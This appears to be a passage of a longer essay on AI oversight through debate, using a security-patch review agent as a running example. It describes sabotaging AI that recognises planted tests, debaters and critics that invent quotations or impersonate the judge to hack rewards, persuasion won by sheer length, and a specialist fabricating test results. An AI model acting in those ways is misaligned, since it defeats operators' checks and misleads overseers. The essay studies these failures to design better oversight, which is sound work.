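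The operator can make the record more informative by planting dangerous patches that look like valuable targets. An honest specialist would catch 90% of them, while a saboteur that approves every valuable target would fail on the first. But a saboteur that recognises the tests will pass them all. To make the tests harder to recognise, the operator can take real changes to the login code, put a known flaw back into some of them, and send them through the normal queue.

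## Debate: letting an opponent question the expert

If the patch-merging agent doesn't know enough to question its specialist, the operator can have a second AI system do it. In debate, this opponent earns a reward for exposing flaws in the specialist's verdict, and a judge decides which of them is right.

Many papers on teams of models use "debate" to mean a discussion, which fails in different ways from a debate between opponents. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually ending with a shared answer or a vote. No model gains by exposing another's mistake, and no outside judge rules on the arguments.

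### The rules and the premise

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. The rules are short:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.
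4. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

A weak judge can sometimes settle a hard question this way because each objection narrows the dispute. Suppose an agent claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can make the agent say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which one. After about 30 halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

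An argument about the patch could narrow in the same way. The specialist says the patch blocks every oversized request, and the opponent says compressed requests get through. The specialist replies that the server unpacks requests before it measures them, so the dispute now depends on the order of two lines of code. The agent can check that order, even if it could not audit the whole patch.

Debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues tested this premise on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of a digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the program sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any, which made lying harder than it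 is in ordinary language.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes the premise by proving that, where a suitable debate protocol exists for a problem, the side with the right answer has the higher expected reward, even with limited computing time. The judge in that proof is an algorithm. Irving and colleagues warned that human judges may simply side with what they already believe.

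### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave the debaters information the judge lacked. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments, and a program marked which quotations really came from the story. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time.

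| Judge | Unaided (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The result depended on the marked quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent its own version of the story and the judge couldn't tell.

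Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, widened the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but debate clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The researchers also let the lone consultant choose its side, which is closer to the security specialist's position. Judges then believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They followed wrong choices less often when an opponent could object.

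### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a setup very close to the patch case. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic gave its own view and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution throughout, decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model argued alone.

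The gains below are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Debater / judge | Gain from adding the critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
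| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often, which in the patch example would mean fewer bad merges.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges mostly summarised the critic's opinion as testimony. The three pairs that met both conditions were also the most capable, so five pairs are too few to tell which factor matters most.

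Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score, so they would have done about as well by copying its verdicts, at least in this experiment, where nobody had told the critic to mislead. An agent that copies its critic is only trusting a different AI system.

### What training does to debaters

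Debate began as a training method, but for years most experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the model trained alone, its reward from the judge rose while its accuracy fell, and by late in training nearly every solution included text impersonating the judge or a critic.

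The researchers then trained the same model in a second role, as a critic rewarded by the amount the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more for tasks with no answer key, because a developer can't tell when to stop training.

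The critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for winning, and by late in training they rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, long critiques beat almost every solution, right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left critics less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it ruled, critics began inventing quotations, which the judge accepted. Letting the solver reply then helped, though rebuttals had added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Perhaps replies help more once training has led the critic to make deceptive arguments.

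Knowing the truth and convincing a judge of it also turned out to be separate skills. The critic, trained on the true answers, became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Wells and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that accuracy rose in similar training, but critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

### People and models as judges

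People find it hard to judge a lone adviser by its arguments alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and logic questions, then discuss some of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When nobody told them afterwards who had been right, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

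In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps. People chose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that read only one model's case, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

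The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points lower, so the two groups finished only nine points apart. With 507 people spread over five conditions, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gained much less. These are their scores when nobody had told them what to believe beforehand:

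| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models had little to learn from a debate because they already knew the facts. By contrast, the Claude judge in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues could solve only 29% of the puzzles by itself. So an opponent will probably help the patch-merging agent most when it provides something the agent lacks but can check, such as a working attack.

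### Discussion among agents

Without a judge or a reward for finding mistakes, agents tend to converge whether or not they are right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) had three copies of a small model discuss questions over three rounds, while other copies reconsidered alone for just as long as a control. Discussion beat a simple vote on the first answers by 1.2 points in two of the three models tested, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points in the third. But all three copies settled on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after discussion than after reconsidering alone. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, their three votes were worth about 1.05 independent votes after twelve rounds of discussion.

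*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why such discussions peak early. Each further round of criticism helps less, while the agents read more and more of the same text and their answers grow more alike.

Batra and colleagues also looked at when a model changes its mind. They forced it to choose right after it had read the other answers, before it wrote any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes that followed discussion had already happened by then, compared with 22.3% of the changes the model made alone. An agent may therefore decide to merge a patch before it writes its reasons, and an operator who reads them may not learn what convinced it.

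A peer's stated reliability did affect the models' answers. Describing its record as strong instead of poor typically multiplied the odds of a model adopting its answer by 1.8, 2.4 or 6.7, depending on the model. Calling it a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 or 2.2. Tang and Lin had found that a good record added little to a specialist's influence, but they never described a bad one. The results may differ because a poor record lowers trust more than a good one raises it.

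*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes an agent persuasive by having models argue for wrong answers to questions that a second model had answered correctly. Including the persuader's step-by-step reasoning raised its success rate by 21 points on average. The second model gave in 3 to 10 points less often when it could think before answering.

Then they replaced the persuader's reasoning with other text of the same length. Success was 46% with no reasoning, 66% with the original reasoning, 62% with random tokens, and 71% with the conclusion repeated. Content still mattered somewhat, because another model's reasoning about the same question lowered success to 32%. But much of the advantage came from length, the same weakness that critics exploited in the training by Kenton and colleagues. An operator can guard against it by limiting message length and passing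 on only the parts an agent can check.

### Debate or critical questions for the patch?

Like the judge in consultancy, an agent that asks the specialist critical questions has only one source and must find the weak points itself. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, when the consultant was wrong, judges most often failed because they didn't draw out the crucial quotation. An opponent that has read the code can point to a flaw that no standard question mentions, such as a second route to the same security hole. However, the operator then has to run another competent system, one it has some reason to trust.

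Carneades assigns the burden of proof separately for each question, while in debate each side must produce whatever will convince the judge. An opponent rewarded for winning will object to safe patches as well as dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are dangerous, and the opponent raises a plausible objection to 80 of those and to 180 of the safe ones. If any plausible objection blocks a merge, the agent rejects 180 safe patches to stop 80 dangerous ones. If the opponent must supply a working attack, and can do so for 60 of the 80, the agent rejects no safe patches but merges 40 dangerous ones instead of 20. If there are not too many disputed patches, an operator could hold them for a human reviewer.

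Debate is weakest when the specialist and its opponent miss the same flaw, because neither will raise it and the judge will see an argument about something else. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. An opponent that believes the patch is safe may therefore make a poor case against it, even when the patch is dangerous. Asking the specialist "What did you check?" can help even if neither system has seen the flaw. The answer might reveal that nobody tested the login page, although only a test would show whether the page is safe.

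If one side argues better, the judge needs a way to check the disputed point. An agent using critical questions has the same problem, since a fluent specialist can answer them all well. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a strict remedy for a person questioning a single model. A reply counts as evidence only if it passes a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. Questions that only clarify the claim can guide later checks but provide no evidence themselves.

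For example, suppose the specialist reports 20 tests but made up the results of ten. Rerunning one at random exposes the fraud half the time. The chance of missing it falls to about 3% after five such checks and 0.1% after ten. But the agent can also wrongly reject an honest report at each check. If it carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, an honest report has a 90% chance of passing five checks and an 82% chance of passing ten. So more questioning is not always better, even when every question is a good one.

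### Could the six questions guide a debate?

An operator could give Walton's questions to the opponent as a plan for cross-examination. The opponent would get the specialist's past verdicts, its original message and the logs of its review, and each objection would have to name a critical question and point to a record. For example, to object that the specialist reviewed an earlier draft, the opponent would have to cite the version number from the log. Requiring records would make invented quotations easier to catch. The opponent should also be free to raise a flaw in the code itself, or the operator loses the main advantage of having an opponent.

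The judge would need to distinguish undercutters from rebutters, because an opponent trying to win may present a poor record or a missing test as proof that the patch is dangerous. So the judge should rule first on whether the specialist's verdict still counts as evidence, and then on whether anyone has shown that the patch works or fails. If the verdict no longer counts and there is no other evidence, the agent should hold back the patch.

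None of the debate experiments described here tested the six questions. In the closest evidence, Elasky and colleagues found that judges benefited when they checked the critic's claims, which is a reason to make the ruling depend on checks. Less encouragingly, Khan and colleagues found that people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read the transcript. But those questions were about a story, with quotations already verified, and the debaters' competence and honesty as sources were hardly at issue.

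A direct test would give three groups of judges the same set of debates about patches with known defects. One group would get the six questions, another would get a general instruction of equal length to be careful, and the third would get neither. The opponent would be right in only half the debates, so that a judge who always distrusted the expert would do no better than chance. The ruling form should have a seventh line for the result of the judge's own test, which the six questions don't cover.
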